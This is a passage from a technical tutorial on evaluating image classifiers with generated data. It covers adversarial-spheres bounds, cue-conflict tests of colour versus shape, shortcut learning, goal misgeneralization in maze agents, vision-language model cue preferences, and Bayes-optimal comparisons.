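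Gilmer and colleagues use this to prove an upper limit on the average distance $d$ to the nearest error. For small $\mu$ and dimension $n$, the limit is approximately

$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. For $\mu = 1\%$ and $n = 500$, this is $2.33/22.4 \approx 0.10$. Doubling the distance to 0.21 would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The limit holds for every classifier, whatever its design or training.

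In 60 trained networks of three designs, the average distance to an error was close to the maximum possible for the network's error rate, wherever that rate was high enough to measure. These networks were therefore not unusually fragile for their error rates, and a different design with the same error rate could not have been much less fragile.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The rule "inner sphere if the length is below 1.15" is always right, and moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot change its answer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, incorrectly describe the spheres result as holding even for an optimal classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a classifier can also learn to be nearly perfect on this task, including on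 adversarial examples. Its method links points that are closer together than a threshold distance. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer ones isolated.

#### A network whose errors can be calculated

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could determine without sampling. It computes

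$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are learned coefficients. It assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 did.

When they limited the training set to one million points, 325 coefficients fell outside the range, but a test on 20 million points again found no errors. They estimated the error rate at about $10^{-20}$, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of $10^{-11}$. At the lower rate, a computer testing a billion random points per second would need about 3,000 years to find one error.

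If a single coefficient is too high, say $\alpha_1 = 1.1$, an inner-sphere point on the first axis gets a sum of 1.1, and the network wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere. But a random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so its sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out.

### Whether the spheres explain errors on photographs

Image classifiers also have adversarial examples, often with changes that people can't see. The theorem would explain them if photographs were spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere, but the evidence is mostly against this. Gilmer and colleagues themselves constructed a region that covers 1% of MNIST and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A standard network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow a much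 more robust classifier with a similar error rate.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate the limit that geometry sets on robustness for a real dataset. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) refined the method and applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Prescott and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. They estimated that geometry would permit an imperfect classifier to withstand all such changes on more than 93% of images, up from an earlier estimate of 82%. They did not produce such a classifier, but their result makes it unlikely that geometry is the main cause of the failures on CIFAR-10.

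In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a small region and these regions are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the classes in three image collections occupy very small volumes, so theorems of this type make no useful prediction for them. Yet when they trained networks on the same images at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the average change per pixel needed to cause an error generally fell as the resolution rose. They leave open whether the data or the networks caused this fall.

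Two other explanations involve more than the error rate on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) examined errors on images with random noise. Suppose a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each of the 3,072 pixel values. The noisy copies are at a distance of about 5.54 from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Several neural networks showed nearly the same relationship between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error. This supports a geometric explanation based on errors in noise rather than errors on clean images, which are much rarer.

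Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas the set of real images in a class has about 10 to 20. So almost any image is close to an input that the network confidently puts in the wrong class. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This is a correlation, but it fits the evidence from photographs better than the spheres theorem does. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise treats the theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

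### Searching within the generator

On a generated task, it is useful to search for errors as well as sample. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compares two kinds of search on drawings of curves, labelled by whether the curve crosses itself. A network trained on 66 million drawings had an accuracy of 98.75%. Searching for small changes to individual pixels lowered its accuracy to 12.86%, while searching for changes to the generator's settings, then redrawing the curve and recalculating the label, lowered it only to 94.8%.

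The generator could not have drawn nearly any of the altered images from the pixel search, so the oracle has no label for those images, and the researchers had to assume that the original label still applied. The oracle can confirm only the errors found by the search over settings, which in the running example changes a shape's position, size and shade within their allowed ranges. The designer should report these errors separately, because a search shows that errors exist but not how common they are.

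### What to report

The main result is the disagreement rate for each combination, along with the number of images tested. Suppose the designer tests a network on 1,000 images from each of the nine combinations in the running example, and the network misclassifies 90 blue circles and no other images. Its disagreement rate for blue circles is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 11%. For each of the other eight combinations, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, or about 0.5% if all nine bounds must hold at once.

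The designer should also report the combination with the highest error rate, but measure it again on new images, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If a network errs on 1% of images in each of the 729 combinations and the designer tests 30 images from each, there is a 91% chance that at least one combination will show an error rate of 10% or more. A second sample from that combination alone would reveal the mistake.

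An overall rate is the average of the rates per combination, weighted by how often each combination occurs, so it means little without the sampling distribution. For the network that errs on 9% of blue circles, the table gives the overall rate under three distributions. In the first, all shapes are equally common and 95% have their matching colour, as in the design with rare exceptions.

| Test images | Share of blue circles | Overall disagreement rate |
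|---|---|---|
| 95% with matching colours | 0.83% | 0.075% |
| All nine combinations equally often | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Only the six conflict combinations | 16.7% | 1.5% |

The network is the same in every row, although its overall rate varies by a factor of 20 across rows. Training the same design again could produce a network with different rates, so these figures describe only the network the designer tested.

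## Finding out whether a classifier uses colour or shape

Error rates for each combination show where a classifier fails, but not always which cue it used. To find that out, the designer draws conflict images and counts how many of the classifier's answers match each cue.

### The conflict test

In the running example, the test has four steps.

1. Train the network on the diagonal design, in which red circles have label 1, blue squares label 2 and green triangles label 3.
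2. Test the network on new images of the same three combinations. If its accuracy is well below 100%, it has not properly learned either cue, and its answers to conflict images will mean little.
3. Draw an equal number of images from each of the other six combinations, with size, position and shade varying at random as before.
4. Compare each answer with the labels that belong to the image's colour and shape. For a blue circle, the answer 2 follows colour, 1 follows shape and 3 follows neither.

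As with the stars and moons, neither cue is wrong in itself, so the test needs a factor oracle rather than a label oracle. Answers that follow neither cue help show whether the network is guessing, since random guessing would produce them a third of the time.

### Scoring the answers

Scimeca and colleagues give a network a separate score for each cue. Suppose there are $K$ factors with $L$ values each, and $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image whose first factor has value $i_1$, whose second has value $i_2$, and so on. The score of network $f$ on cue $k$ is

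$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k\big].$$

This is the share of answers that match cue $k$ when all combinations are equally common. (The paper prints the first exponent as a small $k$, but the sum has $L^K$ terms.)

They prove that a network scores 1 on a cue only if it follows that cue on every image, and that it then scores exactly $1/L$ on every other cue. In the running example, a network that always follows colour gives label 1 to the red circle, the red square and the red triangle, but only the red circle's label matches its shape. One label in three also matches for blue and for green, so the network's shape score is $3/9 = 1/3$.

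Suppose a network classifies the three matched combinations perfectly, and on conflict images 70% of its answers follow colour, 25% follow shape and 5% follow neither.

| | Three matched combinations | Six conflict combinations | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches colour | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Answer matches shape | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Answer matches neither | 0% | 5% | 3.3% |

The colour score over all nine combinations is $(3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.70)/9 = 0.80$, and the shape score is $(3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.25)/9 = 0.50$. The matched images inflate both scores because every correct answer on them counts for both cues. The network follows shape on only a quarter of the images whose colour and shape indicate different classes, although the shape score could suggest that it does so half the time.

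The size of the inflation depends on the number of values. If a share $s$ of the conflict answers follows a cue, and the matched answers are all correct, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{L}\Big)s.$$

With ten colours and ten shapes instead of three of each, the same behaviour on conflict images would give scores of 0.73 and 0.33. When there are two cues, it is therefore better to report results on the conflict images alone.

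The formula is more useful when there are many cues. Scimeca and colleagues correlated four factors, each with three values. With only three labels, at least two of the four cues must point to the same label on every image, so a single answer can't show which cue the classifier uses, but the scores over all 81 combinations can.

Another common score leaves out the answers that follow neither cue. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, 2026) divide the number of answers that match one cue by the number that match either, which would give the example network a colour share of $70/95$, or 74%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026) object that such ratios don't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that follows shape on 8% of images and texture on 2% gets the same ratio as one that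 follows them on 80% and 20%, although the first network's answers usually match neither cue. Reporting the share of answers that follow each cue and the share that follow neither avoids this problem.

Counts also don't show how close each decision was. Two networks might both choose the colour label on every conflict image. The first might give the colour label a probability of 0.55 and the shape label 0.45, while the second gives them 0.99 and 0.01. A small change in training could reverse the first network's answers. Gavrikov and colleagues measure how evenly a network divides its probability between the cues. For two cues with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, their measure is $1 - 2\,|q - \tfrac12|$, which is 0.90 for the first network and 0.02 for the second.

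The designer should list the colour share for each combination separately, as with error rates. A network that followed shape on every red image and colour on all the others would have an overall colour share of 67%, close to that of the example network.

### Which cues won in 2021

Scimeca and colleagues ran their test on dSprites, to which they had added colours. The four correlated factors were colour, shape, scale and orientation. They trained a plain feedforward network, the convolutional network ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. They trained each network ten times from different starting weights.

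All three networks scored close to 100% on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on each of the other cues, as the proposition predicts for a network that uses only colour. Some of ResNet20's answers followed scale, shape or orientation instead, in that order of frequency. When the researchers left colour out of the correlated factors, scale became the dominant cue.

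They explain this order by the simplicity of each rule. To estimate simplicity, they trained versions of ResNet20 of different widths and looked for the smallest that could fit the labels with a training error below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theoretical work suggests that if someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability $p(f)$ of getting a particular function $f$ is at most roughly

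$$2^{-a\,C(f) + b},$$

where $C(f)$ is the complexity of the function and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants. Simple functions would then occupy much more of the space of possible weights, and training would be more likely to end at one of them.

Scimeca and colleagues tested this by taking networks that followed one cue, disturbing their weights and retraining them on the diagonal images. Networks that had followed colour still did so after large disturbances, while those that had followed shape, scale or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew. These results fit the explanation, but they cover only four cues. Shape also withstood larger disturbances than scale, although ResNet20 had favoured scale over shape. Finally, the parameter count is only a substitute for the formula's complexity term, which nobody can compute exactly.

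They repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Networks of all three kinds followed ethnicity most often, then gender, then age, but none of these cues dominated as colour had. The three cues together also failed to account for the networks' accuracy on matched photographs, so the networks had probably found another, unlabelled cue. When the data come from a generator, the designer can look for such a cue beforehand by auditing the nuisance factors.

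Classifiers do not always favour colour over other factors. Eulig and colleagues used the diagonal design on all 30 ordered pairs of the factors in DiagViB-6 and trained several networks on each. When hue was the shortcut for shape, ResNet18's accuracy on the conflict images was zero, meaning none of its answers followed shape. But position took precedence over every other factor, including hue, and every other factor took precedence over texture. The result for texture is unsurprising, since ResNet18 had trouble learning texture even without a shortcut.

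They also noticed that the accuracy for one factor, when a second was the shortcut, was usually about 1 minus the accuracy with the roles reversed. This follows from the design, because the shape task and the hue task are identical on the diagonal. The two accuracies are therefore the shares of conflict answers that follow shape and hue, which must add up to 1 unless some answers follow neither.

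Pretraining can change this ranking. A ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs relied more on hue than on position. Eulig and colleagues suggest that a network has little need to represent an object's position to classify ImageNet. They caution that their ranking depends on the dataset and that they chose the values for each factor arbitrarily.

### Weakening the correlation

If a classifier uses hue instead of shape when hue predicts the label perfectly, the natural remedy is to make hue less reliable. In DiagViB-6, breaking the correlation in 5% of the training images raised ResNet18's accuracy on shape from 0 to 0.98. However, the training set then included all nine combinations of hue and shape, with roughly 365 images of each rare one, so the network could have learned the rare combinations individually instead of learning to ignore hue.

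Designs that test the network on unseen combinations gave weaker results. With hue as the shortcut for scale, accuracy on the unseen combinations was 0.01 in the diagonal design, and 0.19, 0.42 and 0.53 after the researchers added one, two and three combinations to training. The design with one locked pair hardly helped. In the running example, the network would still classify a blue circle by its colour. Lightness was a partial exception, but the gain varied greatly between selections of values.

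*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of reliability in more detail, using texture instead of colour as the shortcut. In its simplest task, the label is one of four shapes, each usually paired with a matching texture. A small convolutional network reached an accuracy of 0.894 on matched images but only 0.056 on conflict images, where 87.9% of its answers followed texture. A small transformer did the same, with accuracies of 1.000 and 0.038. When the convolutional network first trained on shapes with random textures, its accuracy on matched images was nearly unchanged at 0.877, but its accuracy on conflict images rose to 0.812.

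The networks strongly favoured texture in Park and colleagues' experiments, but favoured the other factor in every DiagViB-6 comparison involving texture. They had difficulty learning the DiagViB-6 textures, but evidently not those used by Park and colleagues. Both results apply to the particular ways texture and shape were drawn, so neither supports a general ranking of the two factors.

Park and colleagues set the strength of the shortcut with a match probability $m$, as Hermann and Lampinen did, and also convert it to bits of information about the label. With $K$ equally common labels, the texture provides

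$$\log_2 K + m \log_2 m + (1-m)\log_2\frac{1-m}{K-1}$$

bits. For three labels, this is 1.58 bits at $m = 1$ and zero at $m = 1/3$. At $m = 0.95$ it is still 1.25 bits, so a small share of exceptions removes about a fifth of the information.

Two larger experiments used networks with fixed weights and trained only a linear classifier on their outputs. One set of images contained handwritten digits drawn in textured strokes, and the other contained CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with a texture. "Texture choice" in the table is the share of conflict answers that follow texture.

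| Match probability in training | Digits: conflict accuracy | Digits: texture choice | Photographs: conflict accuracy | Photographs: texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0.589 | 0.051 | 0.569 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.090 | 0.552 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.183 |
| 0.75 | 0.383 | 0.313 | 0.449 | 0.293 |
| 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.975 | 0.114 | 0.855 |

Most of the damage occurs in the last step, when the exceptions disappear. Meanwhile, accuracy on matched images rises steadily, from 0.617 to 0.987 for the digits and from 0.579 to 1.000 for the photographs. A developer who chose the classifier with the best ordinary test score would therefore get the one that depends most on texture.

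Degrading the training images did not raise accuracy on conflict images as long as texture still predicted the label. On photographs, conflict accuracy was 0.056, lower than with clear images. The lower overall accuracy of classifiers trained with unreliable textures does not fully explain the differences. One vision transformer had almost the same accuracy on matched images when trained at $m = 0.50$ (0.894) as when trained on degraded images (0.891), but its accuracy on conflict images was 0.725 in the first case and 0.037 in the second.

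Further training removed the benefit of an unreliable shortcut. Park and colleagues trained whole networks on the photographs, first at various match probabilities and then on images where texture was highly predictive. After the first stage at $m = 0.10$, conflict accuracy was 0.305 and texture choice was 0.068. About 63% of answers followed neither cue, so these networks had avoided the shortcut without learning to recognise the objects well. After one pass through the second-stage images, conflict accuracy was 0.047 and texture choice was 0.827, and after 48 passes every answer followed texture.

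### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training procedure can follow different cues even when only their random seeds differ. The seed is the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to measure this variation. Each agent is a network that moves through a maze and learns by trial and error, receiving a reward when it reaches a goal.

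During training, the agents' goal was a yellow line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so an agent that followed shape would go to the line and one that followed colour would go to the gem. Di Langosco and colleagues ran this test in 2022 and found that the agents reliably went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later discovered that the program shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent received them, which made lines disappear about 50% of the time and gems about 20%. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends.

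They also measured how often an agent with a full preference would reach its preferred object first. An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident. When they made one of the objects invisible, an agent still stepped on it first in about 20% of mazes, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. To check that the agents could still find their way, they recorded the number of steps, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

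Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem.

The colour channels largely explain this. A computer stores an image as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and pure yellow consists of full red and full green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either channel. In the red channel, a yellow gem is bright and a green line is dark, so an agent that relied on red would go to the gem. In the green channel, both objects are bright, so an agent that relied on green could go to the line. The researchers compared each agent's preference between a red and a green line with its preference between a red line and a yellow gem. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variance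 in the second, so other factors may also have influenced the agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape probably mattered to it as well.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one run in 512 behaves this way, a designer who trains ten networks has about a 2% chance of seeing it. By the $3/n$ rule, a 95% chance would take about 1,500 runs.

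Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how the order of training affects such preferences. Their goals were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in black, red or blue. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

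On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Scimeca and colleagues found. Brown and Young attribute this to the convolutional design of their network. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet20 is also convolutional and favoured colour. The specific colours and shapes also mattered. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all.

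Early goals still affected agents' preferences after the second stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a property, the second stage strengthened the preference for that property at the expense of the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses therefore valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. Park and colleagues, however, found that later training erased the effects of earlier training. The results may differ because their later images rewarded the use of texture, whereas the mazes with red crosses contained no blue objects, so nothing discouraged an agent from pursuing them.

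Brown and Young also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Its average prediction error was 0.151. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well (0.153), while one that considered only the last stage did clearly worse (0.204). Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than comparisons between individual agents.

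### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Because it has already been trained on a large collection of images, researchers usually test whether it uses colour or shape by putting a few ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of training it on a diagonal design.

In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) used photographs of toy geometric shapes to test whether models rely on colour or shape. In one task, they showed a model a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked it to name a yellow cube or a green sphere. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced. Across this and two other tasks, the models moderately favoured shape over colour, though how strongly varied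 by model and task.

In both tasks that involved naming, the models favoured shape more strongly when given photographs than when given descriptions such as "a red cube". In descriptions, the property mentioned first had more influence, so a tester who describes the shapes in words may measure an effect of the wording.

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, changed one property of an object at a time and asked whether its invented name still applied, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their 90 objects included familiar things, hybrids and completely new ones. When the colours were shifted, four of the five models still gave ratings close to 7, but Molmo2's ratings fell below 5. Removing parts eventually lowered ratings to between 1 and 2. In 2,400 human judgements, changes of shape also mattered more than changes of colour.

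However, these models applied the name too readily. By the tenth level of part removal or deformation, people's ratings had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. When shown pairs of completely different objects, one model still gave 30% of the pairs a rating of 6. A high rating after a colour change is therefore weak evidence by itself. The drop after a shape change is more informative, though nobody can say how large a colour change is equivalent to removing a limb.

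Newer models also differ in their preferences. Gavrikov and colleagues tested open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families on seven conflicts, none of them between colour and shape. In one, they printed the name of one object across a picture of another. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that matched the picture ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%, depending on model size.

Instructions could reverse some of these preferences. One Gemma model followed the printed word in 10.8% of its answers to a neutral question, and in 99.6% when the prompt told it to use the word. Prompts had much less effect on other conflicts, such as the one between fine detail and coarse outlines. Several of the cues that prompts had little effect on were hard to recover from the part of the model that processes images. A vision-language model's cue preference therefore depends on both the model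 and the prompt.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Some researchers object that forcing cues to conflict is too crude a test to show what a network relies on. Most of the debate concerns a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and found that networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture while people followed shape.

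Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this setup tests only two cues and leaves out others, such as colour. They also argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is more prominent, even if the network depends more on another cue in ordinary images. In the 2019 images, the texture covered the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already measured the effect of this. The network's preference for texture rose linearly as the texture was gradually restored to a white background.

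Burgert and colleagues propose suppressing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. They blurred fine detail to suppress texture, and cut images into squares and shuffled them to suppress shape. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% after a coarse shuffle disrupted the overall shape, but only 28% after a finer shuffle also disrupted the shapes of parts. People kept 76% after the finer shuffle. Among networks trained by newer methods, a ResNet50 kept 62% and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. The researchers conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape.

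Kim and colleagues agree that the 2019 images are unreliable, and found that people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. But they object that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine textures and still report a ratio. They recommend using separate sets of images for shape and texture, and scoring the network by how highly it ranks the correct label among all its possible labels.

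A generator avoids many of these problems because it samples colour and shape separately, and the designer can check that both are easy to recognise. How prominent each feature is can still affect the result. A larger shape has more coloured pixels and a clearer outline, so the designer should repeat the conflict test at several sizes and levels of colour saturation.

The designer can also remove cues in the running example. Drawing every shape in the same grey removes colour, and replacing every shape with a disc removes shape. Suppose a network follows colour on every conflict image but labels 95% of the grey shapes correctly. It has learned both cues and uses shape only when colour is missing. The conflict test alone would have suggested that it had not learned to use shape.

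Removing a cue can mislead in other ways. The network was never trained on grey shapes, so a low score may mean only that the images are unfamiliar. A high score does not prove that the network normally ignores the missing cue, since another cue may have taken its place. The same caution applies to the 80% that ResNet50 kept without texture.

Park and colleagues used both kinds of test on their photographs. When texture had predicted the label perfectly in training, accuracy was 0.114 on conflict images and 0.356 after they removed the texture. So the classifiers could recognise some objects without texture that they misclassified when the texture conflicted with the label. When texture had matched the label only by chance in training, the two accuracies were 0.569 and 0.659.

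## Comparing a classifier with the best possible one

The conflict test shows which cue a classifier follows, but not whether following it is a mistake. In most of the tasks described so far, the image fully determines the label, so the best classifier uses only the intended cue and never errs. In other tasks, the image only partly determines the label, so some errors are unavoidable and a classifier may do best by combining a strong cue with a weak one. For these tasks, the designer compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal one, using an oracle that returns probabilities.

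### Images that do not settle the label

The running example leaves gaps between its colour ranges so that every shade has a clear label. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) filled such gaps on purpose. Each of their 15,000 generated images shows one circle or ellipse on a black background. In 6,000 images the colour is pure red, green or blue, and the shape is a circle or an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. In the other 9,000 the generator picks the hue and the ratio of the axes at random, turns them into a probability for each label, and draws labels from those probabilities.

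If an image has a hue of 60° and an axis ratio of 1.3, its colour is halfway between pure red (0°) and pure green (120°), so each colour gets a probability of 0.5. Its shape is 30% of the way from circle (ratio 1) to ellipse (ratio 2), so "circle" gets 0.7 and "ellipse" 0.3. Colour and shape are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

| | Circle | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.35 | 0.15 |
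| **Green** | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Schmarje and colleagues use the same example image, but they swap the shares of circle and ellipse and print blue instead of green.

The four numbers are the image's posterior, $p(y \mid x)$. Here the designer chose the posterior directly and drew the label from it. With the grey discs described earlier, the designer chose how discs of each class look, and Bayes' rule gave the posterior. Either way, the Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most probable label, and the Bayes error is its average error rate:

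$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{Bayes}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\Big].$$

On the example image, red circle and green circle are the most likely labels, each with probability 0.35. The best classifier can answer either, and it will be wrong 65% of the time. Half of the grey discs are between 15 and 20 pixels wide, where both labels are equally likely. The best classifier gets half of these wrong and all the others right, so the Bayes error is 25%.

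The Bayes error of Schmarje and colleagues' set is also easy to work out if the generator draws hue and axis ratio uniformly. The more probable colour and the more probable shape then each have an average probability of 0.75, so the best combination has an average probability of $0.75^2 \approx 0.56$. Since 40% of the images are clear, the best possible accuracy is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5625 \approx 74\%$. This fits the labels they drew, of which 74.4% matched the most common label for their image.

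No classifier can average more than about 74% on these ambiguous images when it is scored against a single label drawn at random for each image. A trained network scored 87.9% without beating that optimum, because it was scored against each image's most common label, and a classifier can reach 100% on that measure. A designer who reports accuracy on ambiguous images has to say which measure they used.

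### Splitting the loss

Accuracy also ignores how confident a classifier is. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not. If a classifier gives label $y$ the probability $q(y \mid x)$, its expected cross-entropy on image $x$ is

$$-\sum_y p \ln q \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p \ln p}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p \ln \frac{p}{q}}_{\text{KL divergence}},$$

where $p$ and $q$ stand for $p(y \mid x)$ and $q(y \mid x)$. The entropy depends only on the image, so no classifier can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

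For the example image, the entropy is

$$-2\,(0.35 \ln 0.35) - 2\,(0.15 \ln 0.15) \approx 1.30 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Four equally likely labels would have an entropy of 1.39 nats, so this image gives little information about which of the four is correct.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.97 to red circle and 0.01 to each of the other labels. Its expected cross-entropy is $-0.35 \ln 0.97 - 0.65 \ln 0.01 \approx 3.00$ nats, of which 1.70 are KL divergence. A second classifier that gives 0.25 to every label has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. Red circle is as good an answer as any for this image, so measuring accuracy would not reveal that the first classifier is badly overconfident.

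A developer working with photographs sees only the sum of the two terms. If the loss stops falling, the network may have learned everything the images contain, or training may have stalled. The oracle distinguishes these cases for each image. Khorasani and colleagues used this to choose which images to add to a training set. Reaching the same intermediate accuracy took 47.8% fewer labelled images when they picked those with the highest KL divergence than when they picked those the classifier was least certain about. A classifier can be uncertain about an image because the image is ambiguous, in which case it learns little from the label.

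The split also reveals a problem with some methods for cleaning up labels. When Schmarje and colleagues trained a network on one drawn label per image, its average KL divergence was 0.08 nats. When they first revised the labels with DivideMix, a method for finding wrong labels, the divergence rose to 0.33 nats. Many such methods treat disagreement between labels as error, but in this set it carries information about the image.

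### Computing the posterior, and how close networks come to it

If nuisance factors such as position vary, the designer must add up all the ways in which the generator could have drawn an image. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) does this for a task in which an object of one of $K$ classes appears at one of $N$ equally likely positions. The posterior for class $i$ is

$$p(i \mid z) = \frac{\pi_i \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{ni}, \Sigma_{ni})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{nj}, \Sigma_{nj})},$$

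where $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$ and $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_{ni}, \Sigma_{ni})$ is the normal density of image $z$ when an object of class $i$ is at position $n$. The sum has one term per position. With several nuisance factors, it needs a term for every combination of their values, so an exact posterior is practical only for generators with few such factors or a convenient formula.

The paper adds that a model trained on unlimited data converges to this posterior. Real networks do not always come close. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, simulated a camera photographing a uniform grey scene, sometimes with a faint pattern added, and the classifier had to tell whether the pattern was there. The only noise was the random arrival of photons, about 300 per pixel. Photon counts follow a Poisson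 distribution, so the probability of an image, given that the pattern is present or absent, is a product of known Poisson probabilities, one for each pixel. Vision scientists call the optimal classifier based on these probabilities the *ideal observer*.

Reith and Wandell trained a ResNet-18 on 300,000 images for each pattern and contrast, and found the lowest contrast at which the network could detect the pattern reliably. The network's sensitivity is the inverse of that contrast. For striped patterns, it was on average 2.9% below the ideal observer's. It was 5.9% below for faces and 18% below for textures that repeat regularly. For dense, irregular textures, the ideal observer was about three times as sensitive as the network.

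The complexity of the optimal rule can't explain this, because with Poisson noise the ideal observer uses an equally simple rule for stripes and for irregular textures. For any pattern, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is a weighted sum of the photon counts plus a constant. A linear classifier that Reith and Wandell trained for comparison did much worse than the network on stripes, but matched or beat it on several irregular textures. Without the ideal observer, a researcher might have concluded that the irregular textures were harder to detect.

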